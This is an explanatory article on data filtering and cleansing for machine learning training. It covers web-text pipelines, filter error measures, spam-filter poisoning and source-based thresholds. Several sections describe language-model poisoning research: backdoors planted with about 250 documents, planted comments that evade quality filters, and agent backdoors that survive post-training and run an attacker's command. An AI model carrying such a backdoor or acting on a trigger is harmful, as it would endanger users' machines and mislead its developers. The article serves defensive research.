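# Filtering and cleansing training data: source trust, human review and filter updates

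## How data filters work in training and retraining

A training set is the collection of examples from which a machine learning model learns, such as web pages for a language model, labelled photographs for an image recogniser or reported emails for a spam filter. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples, so its behaviour depends on the patterns they contain. Developers therefore use data filters, which are rules or models that determine whether a record enters the training set. Filtering is one part of data cleansing, which also includes correcting and relabelling records before training.

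Most developers do not produce all their own training examples. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on training data, notes that gathering and labelling data takes time and money, so many organisations collect it from outside sources they cannot vouch for. This gives outsiders some control over the finished model. Someone who edits a web page, posts a comment or presses a "report spam" button may change what a model learns without access to the developer's computers. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up offensive statements from the user conversations it learned from. Data poisoning means planting or altering training records to change what a model learns.

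### Unwanted records and poisoned records

Developers filter for unwanted material and for poison, which is data planted to harm a model, and the two need different handling. Unwanted material includes advertising spam, duplicate pages, private data, illegal images and detailed instructions for making weapons. It can do damage even though nobody planted it for that purpose. For example, language models can memorise personal details and repeat them to strangers. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists removing duplicates among the remedies, because it makes a model less likely to memorise particular passages.

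Spam can usually be recognised by its phrases, a duplicate by its match with another page, and an identity number by its format. But a poisoned record may have no visible fault. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) uses test poison that recommends one car maker over another in clear, polite sentences. Any one of these texts could pass for a motorist's opinion. The harm comes from what a model learns from many of them together, so a reader who judges one record at a time has little evidence of poisoning.

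### One web page through a language model pipeline

The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, publishes the data and tools behind its Olmo language models. Its report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the filtering in enough detail to follow a single page through it. The example below is an imaginary hobbyist's article on repairing a bicycle's gear hub, with readers' comments underneath.

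The page reaches the team through Common Crawl, an organisation that downloads public web pages and releases them in large batches. The team took 104 batches, from mid-2013 to late 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents. A text extraction program removes the HTML and leaves plain text. The article remains, and the comments usually do too, as Graf and colleagues found when they ran the same program on pages with comments.

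The next step applies rules that take little compute, and most of these rules don't depend on what the text means. Each row below counts only the pages left after the earlier steps.

| Step | What it removes | Share of the starting pool |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Pages whose address contains a word on a blocklist, mostly spam and adult sites | 0.9% |
| Length | Very short and very long pages | 40.4% |
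| Symbols | Pages with too many symbols or too few letters | 22.1% |
| Repetition | Pages that repeat themselves heavily | 12.5% |
| Line clean-up | Pages with nothing much left once stock phrases such as "items in cart" are gone | 2.8% |
| Language | Pages that do not appear to be in English | 2.4% |
| Sentence rules | Pages with fewer than five sentences, or with many suspicious ones | 3.7% |

A blocklist is a list of words, addresses or file fingerprints, and the filter removes or further checks any record that matches an entry. The language step instead uses a classifier, a model that scores a record for some property, here the probability that the text is English. The filter removes pages that score below a threshold of 0.65. Together the steps in the table remove about 85% of the pool, and nearly half of the removals are pages that are too short.

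The bicycle article is still in the pool, possibly in many copies, since Common Crawl may have visited it every few months for a decade. Deduplication removes the extra copies. The team first computed a short fingerprint of each document's text and kept one document per fingerprint, which cut the pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. To find near-copies, it used MinHash, which estimates the Jaccard similarity of two pages, the number of short word sequences that both contain divided by the number that at least one contains. The team aimed to catch pairs with a similarity of 0.80 or above and kept the most recently crawled version from each group, leaving 9.8 billion documents. Finally, it cut long passages that recur across pages, such as headers and footers, which removed 14% of the text but few whole documents.

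For quality scoring, the last step, the team trained a classifier to tell good text from ordinary web text, using chatbot conversations, answers to instructions and plain-language explanations as examples of good text. The team used the classifier to score each page, then ranked the pages within each of 24 topics. It discarded the bottom 40% in each topic and repeated the best pages up to seven times. After the team also adjusted the balance between topics, the final training mix contained 3.15 billion distinct web documents, about one in eighty of those the team started with.

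The order of the steps is a design choice. *Dolma* (2024) describes the first version of the institute's dataset, for which the team removed duplicate web addresses and documents, then applied quality and content filters, and finally removed duplicate paragraphs. For *Olmo 3*, the team noted that its rule-based filters give the same result in any order, so it made sense to run the slow language step late, when fewer pages remain.

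Cost limits how closely each page can be checked. The rule-based stage used about $11,300 of rented computing, or less than five cents per million pages, which is too little to pay for a careful reading of each one. The team could afford to examine a much smaller pool of 156 million academic PDFs more closely, using language models to find private data. Whether information counted as private still depended on context. A name and an employer are normal on a conference paper but don't belong in training data when they come from a bank statement. The team decided to judge each type of document by whether it is meant for the public, and removed 4.9% of the PDFs.

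### Why a quality filter can miss poison

Nothing in this pipeline checks for deliberate attacks. Graf and colleagues observe that curation filters judge whole documents and are "not specifically designed to detect adversarial injections". If someone plants a forty-word comment under the bicycle article, the page's length, language and symbol count hardly change. Its quality score still reflects mostly the hobbyist's careful prose, so the comment passes the filters along with the article. Graf and colleagues simulated this by replacing genuine comments with planted ones, and saw no significant effect on how the pages fared in extraction and quality filtering.

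The way developers choose their filters leaves the same gap. The *Olmo 3* team tested a set of published sentence rules and kept only the two that improved the dataset. *Dolma* justifies its filtering stages by training a small model and showing that its benchmark results rose as stages were added. This is a sensible way to build a capable model, but it can't detect poison that leaves benchmark scores unchanged, so a filter can do very well on these tests without removing any poison.

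A high quality score can make a poisoned page more harmful. The pipeline repeats its top-scoring pages, so a poisoned page in that group could enter training up to seven times.

Ordinary filters still offer some protection against attackers. Deduplication reduces poison made up of thousands of copies of the same page, and a URL blocklist removes known bad sites regardless of their content. These protections are side effects, so a developer who wants to rely on them would have to measure how well they work.

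### Measuring a filter's mistakes

Suppose a developer has 1,000 records, of which 50 are bad. A classifier scores each record for badness, and the developer picks a threshold, the score at which the filter removes a record. The result might look like this:

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad records | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good records | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

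Suppose a dataset of 1,000 records contains 50 bad ones, and a filter flags 60 records, 40 of which are bad. Recall is the share of bad records that the filter catches, which is 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged records that are bad, which is 40 of 60, or 67%. The other 20 flagged records are false positives, meaning good records that the filter flagged. The 60 flagged records make up the removed set. The remaining 940 make up the accepted set, which still contains 10 bad records.

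Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the developer lowers it, the same classifier might catch 48 of the 50 bad records but also flag 62 good ones. Recall rises to 96% and precision falls to 44%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed bad record does compared with a discarded good one.

Precision also depends on how common bad records are, which matters a lot for poison because it is usually rare. If only one record in 1,000 is bad, the filter in the table still flags about 2% of the good records. It therefore flags about 21 good records to catch at most one bad one, and precision drops below 5%. Anyone who checks the flagged records by hand will spend nearly all of their time on good ones.

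A classifier's precision can be much higher than its recall. *Olmo 3* reports testing its topic classifier on 20,000 documents, with 89% precision and 57% recall for the topic "Adult Content". The label was right about nine times in ten, but the classifier missed more than two in five adult pages. The team used the topics mainly to balance its training mix. A developer who relied on this label alone to keep adult pages out would let many through, and inspecting the removed pages would not reveal the problem because most of them would be correctly labeled.

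### One user report through a spam filter

The developer of a large language model filters a huge collection of data before a training run. Smaller systems often learn from their own users and retrain on a schedule, so new data keeps arriving from people the developer does not know. For example, a mail service might retrain its spam filter every Sunday night. The spam filter is the model, and a separate data filter checks which emails and reports may enter the model's training set.

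On Tuesday a message advertising cheap watches reaches a subscriber's inbox because its spam score fell just short of the spam filter's threshold. The subscriber presses "report spam", and the service stores the message with the label "spam". If the service has a data filter, the filter can accept the report, reject it, or quarantine it, which means holding it out of training until someone has checked it. Without a data filter, the report goes straight into the week's training data. On Sunday the system retrains, and from Monday similar messages score higher and go to the junk folder.

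The cycle then repeats, and the new filter affects what the service learns next because subscribers mostly report what they see in their inboxes. If the filter has wrongly learned to classify invoices as spam, they land in the junk folder, where few people look and fewer press "not spam". Such a mistake can last for weeks because the service receives few of the reports that would correct it.

How a single word acquires a bad reputation is easiest to see in SpamBayes, an older filter that researchers have studied closely. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), SpamBayes scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate training mail. In a simplified version, let *s* be the share of spam messages that contain the word and *h* the share of legitimate messages that do. The word's score is

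*s* / (*s* + *h*)

Suppose a spam filter is trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. The word "gearbox" appears in 5 of the spam messages (0.1%) and 20 of the legitimate ones (0.4%), so its score is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, well within the innocent range. An attacker then sends 100 messages containing the word, and the service files them as spam. The word is now in 105 of 5,100 spam messages, or about 2.1%, and its score rises to 0.84, although the attacker supplied only 1% of the training set. The score rises this much because "gearbox" was rare in the training set, and ordinary mail contains many rare words.

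The attacker's messages are correctly labeled as spam. *Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (2019) describes the same weakness, that a known spammer can count on the system treating their emails as ground truth in later training. Cleansing that only looks for wrong labels would miss these messages.

In 2006, Graham-Cumming's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* described a claim by the mail-security company Postini that spammers were exploiting user corrections to spam filters. According to Postini, spammers padded their messages with innocent words, and when users corrected the filter for letting those messages through, it learned to block innocent mail. Graham-Cumming asked how much evidence supported the company's claim. Firmer evidence came in 2008, when Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an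 attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes useless.

### Kinds of poisoning

Cinà and colleagues sort poisoning by what the attacker wants to achieve, and the aim largely decides whether a developer will notice.

Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's general accuracy. In the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, for example, the attacker sends messages containing a very large set of words. Training on these messages raises each word's spam score, and the filter starts to remove legitimate mail of every sort. The damage is severe but easy to detect, because a developer who tests the retrained filter on a trusted set of ordinary mail will see false positives rise sharply. The developer can then go back to the previous version.

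Targeted poisoning causes mistakes on one or a few inputs without affecting the rest. Nelson and colleagues also demonstrated this against SpamBayes, with an attack that stopped a victim from receiving particular emails. The attacker guesses some of the words in an email the victim is due to receive and puts them in the attack messages. Overall accuracy may barely change, so the usual test will probably miss the problem unless it includes a message much like the target.

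A backdoor is behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. To plant one in an image classifier, an attacker adds training pictures that contain a small pattern and labels them all with a class of the attacker's choosing. The model learns to associate the pattern with that class but still classifies normal pictures correctly. A developer can run thousands of ordinary tests without detecting the backdoor, because none of the test pictures contains the pattern.

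These categories come from research on classifiers, mostly image classifiers, and don't fit language models exactly. A language model that answers with nonsense whenever a certain phrase appears clearly has a backdoor, and Graf and colleagues cite experiments in which about 250 documents were enough to create one. A model that has learned to favour one car maker is harder to classify, because the bias needs no special phrase and leaves the model's general ability intact. It is closest to targeted poisoning, with a whole subject as the target, and a developer would find it only by asking the model about cars.

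## How little bad data can change a model

Before building a filter, a developer has to decide how many bad records it can let through. The limit depends on whether harm increases with the proportion of bad records in the training set or with their number. If the proportion matters, a larger training set can contain more bad records because clean ones dilute them. If the number matters, extra clean data gives no protection, and the same few hundred documents could harm a large model as much as a small one.

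Early experiments on language models measured poisoned data as a share of the training set. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models on 100 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, and poisoned 0.1% of them. They argued that an attacker could reach that share through Wikipedia alone, because earlier research had estimated that someone could alter 6.5% of the English edition just before developers' copies are taken. If an attack always required the same share, an attacker would need 10 billion poisoned tokens for a training set of 10 trillion, which might suggest that the largest models are the safest. The experiment couldn't test this because all of its models were trained on the same amount of text.

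### Number against share

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

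The poisoned documents taught the models a backdoor, which was to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour because it shows up during pretraining, the long first stage when a model learns from general text. On 300 test prompts, they measured how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, models of every size tested ended training with a rise above 200, but with 100 the attack failed.

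The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them hold 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model read 260 billion tokens, and 420,000 divided by 260 billion is about 0.00016%, or one token in roughly 620,000. The same calculation for the other training sets gives these shares:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share from 100 documents (attack failed) | Share from 250 documents (attack worked) |
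|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0028% | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.0007% | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.0008% | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0004% | 0.0011% |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.0002% | 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0001% | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00006% | 0.00016% |

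No single share of poisoned data separates the failed attacks from the successful ones. The smallest model did not learn the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents in 6 billion tokens, a share of 0.0028%, but it did learn it from 250 in 24 billion, a smaller share of 0.0018%. Models of every size learned the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents, most consistently in the runs with 500.

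### Changing the behaviour and the timing

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a subtler behaviour than gibberish, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through its original run. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack had similar success rates in runs that had trained on the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the share.

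The way the poisoned examples were distributed made a small difference. A model trains on batches of examples and adjusts its parameters once after each batch. When the researchers put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments in response to poison, so poisoned examples that share a batch are partly wasted. Poisoned examples scattered across the web would rarely be concentrated in the same batches.

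The stage of training mattered less. The team took copies of Pythia saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and near the end, then trained each on batches of only poisoned text at the same learning rate, the setting that controls how large each adjustment is. All three learned the backdoor within four batches, although the last had already been trained on about four times as much clean text as the first. Later training on clean text weakened the backdoor, but slowly and at a different pace in each run.

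Number also mattered more than share in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the switch to German, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 100,000. The researchers fitted a formula to these results, where *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* the number of poisoned examples:

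success rate ≈ (2 / *n*)^(0.9^*b*)

Under this formula, growing a dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. The team cautions that other formulas would fit about as well. The number needed also depends on the training settings. It fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers raised the learning rate sixteenfold.

The figure of 250 documents probably doesn't apply to every model and behaviour. The team tested a narrow set of behaviours and, in the main experiment, no document counts between 100 and 250. Frontier models are also much larger than the largest model tested, which had 13 billion parameters. There is stronger evidence that adding clean data did not protect the models from a backdoor.

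### Damage that does follow the share

A theory from September 2026 looks at a different kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary, clean text as the share of poison rises. They define the damage as the model's perplexity on clean text divided by that of a matching clean model, minus one. In their own training runs, with models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the damage roughly followed a power law:

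damage ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

Here *ε* is the share of poison, *C* is a constant and *a* is the exponent, which sets how quickly the damage falls as a filter removes poison. Halving the poison cuts the damage by three quarters if *a* is 2, but by less than a third if *a* is 0.5.

Smooth mathematical models of training predict an exponent of 2. A model fully trained on clean data is at a minimum of the error, where small shifts barely raise it. Poison shifts the model from that minimum by a distance proportional to *ε*, and the error rises with the square of that distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and during training, so Halder and colleagues looked for a mechanism that could produce exponents other than 2.

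One simplified learning problem has many separate quantities to estimate, each informed by only some of the records. Most values are moderate but a few are extreme, and a number *q* describes how quickly extreme values become rare. The learner clips every value at some level *τ*. Lowering *τ* limits the influence of poisoned records but discards real information from rare records. The best *τ* balances these two errors, and the result depends on how much clean data there is for each quantity.

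When clean data is scarce, most quantities have no poisoned records, but a poisoned record seriously damages any quantity it does affect because few clean records outweigh it. The total damage is about *K* × *τ*^(−*q*) + *C* × *ε* × *τ*², where *K* and *C* are constants. The two terms balance when *τ* is proportional to *ε*^(−1/(*q*+2)), and the damage is then proportional to *ε*^(*q*/(*q*+2)).

When clean data is plentiful, every quantity receives some poison, but many clean records dilute it. The damage is then about (*A* × *τ*^(−(*q*−1)) + *B* × *ε* × *τ*)², where *A* and *B* are constants. At the best clipping level *τ*, the damage is proportional to *ε*^(2−2/*q*).

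For *q* = 2, the exponent is 0.5 if clean data is scarce and 1 if it is plentiful, so a filter that removes 99% of the poison would cut the damage by 90% in the first case and 99% in the second. These exact figures apply to the simplified problem. Halder and colleagues present the link to real language models as a hypothesis and say that very small shares of poison still need testing.

In both papers, the same share of bad data can do different amounts of harm. In the theory from Halder and colleagues, the harm depends on the clean data around the bad data, and adding more clean data reduces it. In the backdoor experiments, the share hardly matters once the number of poisoned examples is fixed, so adding clean data did not stop the backdoors. Both results can hold because a test on clean text would barely register a backdoor.

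One possible explanation for the difference, which neither paper tests, is that ordinary text almost never contains a rare trigger. However much clean text a developer adds, it supplies few examples of normal responses to the trigger. The trigger would then resemble one of the poorly covered quantities in the theory, where a little poison has an effect because there is no clean data to counteract it. Low-quality text competes with clean examples of the same language, so adding clean text dilutes its effect more.

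### What survives post-training

Companies usually put a pretrained model through post-training before release to turn it into an assistant, often in several stages. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model good answers to copy, direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs of answers with the better one marked, and reinforcement learning rewards it for completing tasks. If these stages reliably removed the effects of poisoned data, pretraining filters wouldn't need to catch as much of it.

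Zhang and colleagues tested the first two stages on models of up to 7 billion parameters. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after both stages. These attacks made the model write gibberish, repeat a private prompt, or favour a chosen product or false fact. The fourth was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but ordinary safety training removed any measurable rise in unsafe answers.

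The gibberish attack survived even at 0.001%, or about 1 million of the 100 billion tokens. At 0.0001%, or about 100,000 tokens, it had no clear effect. Counted in tokens, this threshold roughly matches the one Souly and colleagues found, between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 (250 documents), even though the two teams measured success at different stages of training.

Souly and colleagues did not test their pretraining backdoors against realistic post-training. In a smaller test, they took models that had learned to switch to German and trained them to answer German questions in English. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero in Pythia and below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But this training directly opposed the backdoor's behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't target it so precisely.

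*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) gives stronger evidence that backdoors can survive post-training. It studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The researchers trained three sizes of model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison, and then put each through clean versions of all three post-training stages. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that would run an attacker's program on the user's machine. The researchers tried two kinds of trigger: a rare string that an attacker has to place where the agent will read it, and an ordinary string that may occur naturally in a user's request.

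The agent had 32 tries at each prompt, and the attack counted as a success if the agent issued the command at least once. This measure suits an attacker who can wait for many users to encounter the trigger, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is on a single try. The table gives both the 32-try and single-try success rates after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

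| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, per try | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Rare trigger, per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Results varied widely between runs. For the middle-sized model with the ordinary trigger, the 32-try rate ranged from 24% to 84%. But post-training clearly did not remove the backdoor from the largest model. Its 32-try rate rose from 30% after pretraining to 92% after supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model the format of an agent's conversation and so gave the backdoor a way to take effect. Later stages barely changed the rate. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability.

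The evidence is much weaker at lower doses. With the rare trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once on 20% of prompts when poisoned data made up 0.1% of the total, on 0.8% at a 0.01% share and on 1.4% at a 0.0005% share. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably noise. The lowest dose was 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish reliably. The number needed seems to depend heavily on the behaviour and on how much later training it has to persist through. Because every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, the study can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters. Hu and colleagues also wrongly cite Souly's paper as showing that backdoors survive post-training.

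The effect of model size is also unsettled. Larger models kept more of the agent backdoor, but Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the effect of planted comments favouring one brand, which weakens after post-training. All of these models are small by current standards, so a developer can't assume that either scale or post-training will make up for a filter that misses bad data.

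### Unwanted content that remains

Most unwanted records were not planted by an attacker and contain no trigger, so missing a few of them has different consequences from missing a few poisoned ones. Missed records matter least when they are just low-quality text. A few thousand garbled pages among billions make little difference to a model's general ability, and the developer can measure the damage by testing the model on clean text. For this kind of data, it is sensible to set a target for the share that remains after filtering.

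Dangerous knowledge is harder to express as a share or number of documents, because the effect of filtering depends on whether the remaining documents together contain enough for the model to learn the harmful skill. Removing 95% of the pages on a weapon may be enough if the rest only mention it in passing, but if the rest include a complete set of instructions, the model may still learn them. Many of the removed pages will also have repeated one another, so the percentage removed doesn't measure how much knowledge is gone. To find out whether the filter worked, the developer has to train a model on the filtered data and test what it can do.

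Private records and illegal images differ from other kinds of bad data because each one is a harm in itself. Leaving ten people's bank details in a dataset exposes all ten, however large the dataset is.

### The recall each case requires

For a backdoor, the developer can start from the number of poisoned documents that might arrive and the number the model can tolerate. If an attacker plants *N* documents and the model tolerates *k*, the filter's recall has to be at least

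1 − *k* / *N*

Suppose *k* is 100, the number of poisoned documents that failed to have an effect in Souly's experiment. The table compares this with a limit of 0.0001% of the training data, the share at which Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, that limit would allow about 5,950 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

| Poisoned documents planted | Recall needed if the limit is 100 documents | Recall needed if the limit is 0.0001% of 10 trillion tokens |
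|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | No filter needed |
| 1,000 | 90% | No filter needed |
| 10,000 | 99% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 94% |

The number of poisoned documents is a safer basis for a filtering target than their share of the training data. A developer who relied on share would see no need to filter out 1,000 planted documents, even though 250 were enough at every model size tested. A limit of 100 documents has not been proven safe either. Fine-tuning needs a stricter limit, since a few dozen poisoned examples can be enough. Fine-tuning sets are also far smaller, so closer checks are more practical.

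Because poisoned documents are rare, a filter will also tend to have low precision, meaning that most of what it removes is good data. In a set of 10 billion documents, a filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones would remove 10 million of them to catch a few hundred poisoned ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need "near-perfect recall" and recommend that developers also restrict and monitor what a deployed agent can do.

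For low-quality text, the required recall depends on the exponent in the power law. With an exponent of 1, a filter with 90% recall prevents 90% of the damage. With an exponent of 0.5, it prevents only 68%, and preventing 90% takes 99% recall. A developer can stop tightening the filter when losing the good text it discards harms the model more than the remaining low-quality text does. For dangerous knowledge, developers should set a target result on a capability test and adjust recall until the model meets it. For private and illegal records, the target should be the number of records left in the dataset. A filter with constant recall leaves more of these records, and therefore more harm, as the dataset grows.

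Average recall can also mislead when the bad records come from one attacker. A filter that catches 99% of the bad documents in a varied test set may miss all 250 in a single campaign, because documents written in the same way tend to pass or fail together. Developers should therefore measure recall on each kind of attack and use the lowest result to estimate how many poisoned documents could get through.

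## Setting filter strictness by trust in the source

A developer can reduce how much good text a filter discards by varying the filter's strictness by source. A stricter filter needs less evidence to remove a record. An odd phrase in a company's own product manual is probably a typing error, but the same phrase in an anonymous upload is more suspicious.

### Grading sources

A developer can grade a source by asking who can write to it, who checks the changes, whether its content can change after selection, and how many bad records it has supplied. The table lists typical answers.

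| Source | Who can write to it | Who checks changes | Can it change after selection? | Evidence of past errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own records | Staff with access | The developer | Only if someone alters the stored copy | Internal logs and audits |
| Contracted suppliers | The supplier's staff and subcontractors | The supplier, then the developer on delivery | Not once the developer holds a copy | Error rates in earlier deliveries |
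| Edited reference sites | Often anyone, at least briefly | Editors, usually after publication | Yes, until the developer's copy is made | Public edit history |
| Open web | The site's owner, commenters and any later owner of the address | Often nobody | Yes, at any time | Samples of pages from each site |
| Anonymous submissions | Anyone, as often as they like | Nobody, unless the developer does | Not once received | Very little, since new accounts are cheap |

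The grade should depend on who wrote the record, regardless of where the developer stores it. A mail service keeps spam reports in its own database, but strangers write them, so they should get the same grade as anonymous submissions. A single web page can also have several authors. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl batch and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. Outsiders can add text to such pages even if the site's owner is careful.

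Grading a whole site makes sense only if its pages are similar in quality. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) tested this by running ten classifiers on 3 million documents from about 530,000 hosts (a host is roughly one website). Differences between hosts accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in scores, depending on the classifier. A sample of three pages predicted the quality of a host's other pages with a correlation of 0.53. Five pages raised this to 0.57, and the gains levelled off at 15 to 20 pages.

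Grading an unfamiliar site from a small sample of its pages therefore takes little compute. But roughly half of the variation was between pages on the same host, so the filter still has to check individual pages. The classifiers also measured how useful a page is for training, which reveals little about whether it is poisoned. Training one model with a source and another without it tests for harm more directly, but takes much more compute.

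### The strictness rule

To turn a source's grade into a decision, the developer needs an estimate of the share of the source's records that are bad. This is the prior, the probability that a record is bad before the filter examines it. The filter then checks the record for evidence, such as an unusual string of characters. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, or how many times more often it occurs in bad records than in good ones.

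The calculation is simplest in odds, the probability that a record is bad divided by the probability that it is good. Bayes' rule gives

odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The developer also has to compare two costs. Let C_fp be the cost of losing a good record (a false positive) and C_fn the cost of keeping a bad one (a false negative). If *p* is the probability that the record is bad, removing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_fp, and keeping it has an expected cost of *p* × C_fn. Removal is cheaper when

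*p* × C_fn > (1 − *p*) × C_fp

which rearranges to

*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version that also includes the costs of correct decisions.

Suppose a developer uses a supplier's archive, in which 1 record in 100,000 is bad, and a public forum, in which 1 in 1,000 is bad. The filter finds the same odd string in one record from each, and the string is 100 times as common in bad records as in good ones. Keeping a bad record does 99 times as much harm as losing a good one, so the developer should remove any record whose probability of being bad is above 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%.

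| | Supplier's archive | Public forum |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 99,999 | 1 to 999 |
| Odds after the evidence | About 1 to 1,000 | About 1 to 10 |
| Probability that the record is bad | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| Threshold | 1% | 1% |
| Decision | Keep | Remove |

The filter removes the forum record even though it is probably good, because removing such records from the forum avoids more harm than the value it loses. Suppose the string occurs in 80% of bad records and 0.8% of good ones, and each source supplies a million records. In the forum, removing every record with the string catches 800 bad records and loses about 8,000 good ones. If a good record is worth 1 unit, this loses about 8,000 units of value and avoids 79,200 units of harm. In the archive, the same policy also loses about 8,000 good records but catches only 8 bad ones, which avoids 792 units of harm.

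The rule can also be turned around to find how strong the evidence must be:

likelihood ratio needed = (C_fp / C_fn) ÷ prior odds

With these values, the filter needs a ratio of about 1,010 to remove a record from the archive but only about 10 to remove one from the forum. If 1 record in 100 from a source is bad, the ratio needed falls to 1, so the filter can remove a record without any evidence against it. Above that share, the developer should leave out every record from the source that has no evidence in its favour. A blocklist of web addresses applies this extreme setting to every site on it.

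### Estimating the probabilities and costs

One classifier can serve all the sources if the developer adjusts its scores. Elkan proves a formula that converts a probability that is correct for one share of bad records into the correct probability for another share. Suppose a classifier learned from equal numbers of good and bad records and gives a record a 99% probability of being bad. Because the two groups were equal in size, the odds of 99 to 1 are the likelihood ratio. A developer who used the raw score would remove the record whichever source it came from, but the corrected probability is 9% for a record from the forum and 0.1% for one from the archive.

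The formula assumes that bad records look alike in both sources, and that good records do too. This may not hold for poison, because someone trying to get text into an encyclopedia will probably write differently from someone posting on a forum. The formula also requires calibrated scores, meaning that about 10% of the records with a score of 10% are bad. Elkan warns that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple type common in spam filters, tend to give scores too close to 0 or 1, although they often rank records correctly. If the scores are poorly calibrated, the developer can choose the threshold by testing several on labelled records.

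Odds are also easy to confuse with probability. The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, has an example in which a false positive has a cost of 1 and a false negative a cost of 5. It cites Elkan and gives the threshold as 1/5, but that is the threshold in odds. Elkan's formula gives a probability threshold of 1/6.

The right costs depend on what happens to a record after the filter flags it. In 2000, Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, applied the same rule to mail delivery, where losing a good message is the worse error. They considered three ways of handling suspected spam:

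| What happens to suspected spam | Cost of blocking one good message, in missed spam messages | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The filter deletes it | 999 | 99.9% |
| The filter returns it and asks the sender to resend it to a private address | 9 | 90% |
| The filter marks it but leaves it in the mailbox | 1 | 50% |

In training data, keeping a bad record usually does more harm than removing a good one, because losing one ordinary email barely affects a model. A mail service could therefore deliver a message but keep it out of the training set. Quarantine further reduces the harm of a false positive because someone can check a good record and restore it, so the threshold for quarantine can be lower than for deletion.

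The harm from keeping a bad record is harder to estimate for backdoors. The rule treats every missed record as equally harmful, but the harm from a poisoned document depends on how many others get through the filter, and a single one may do nothing. The developer has to estimate the harm from the whole attack and divide it among the poisoned documents.

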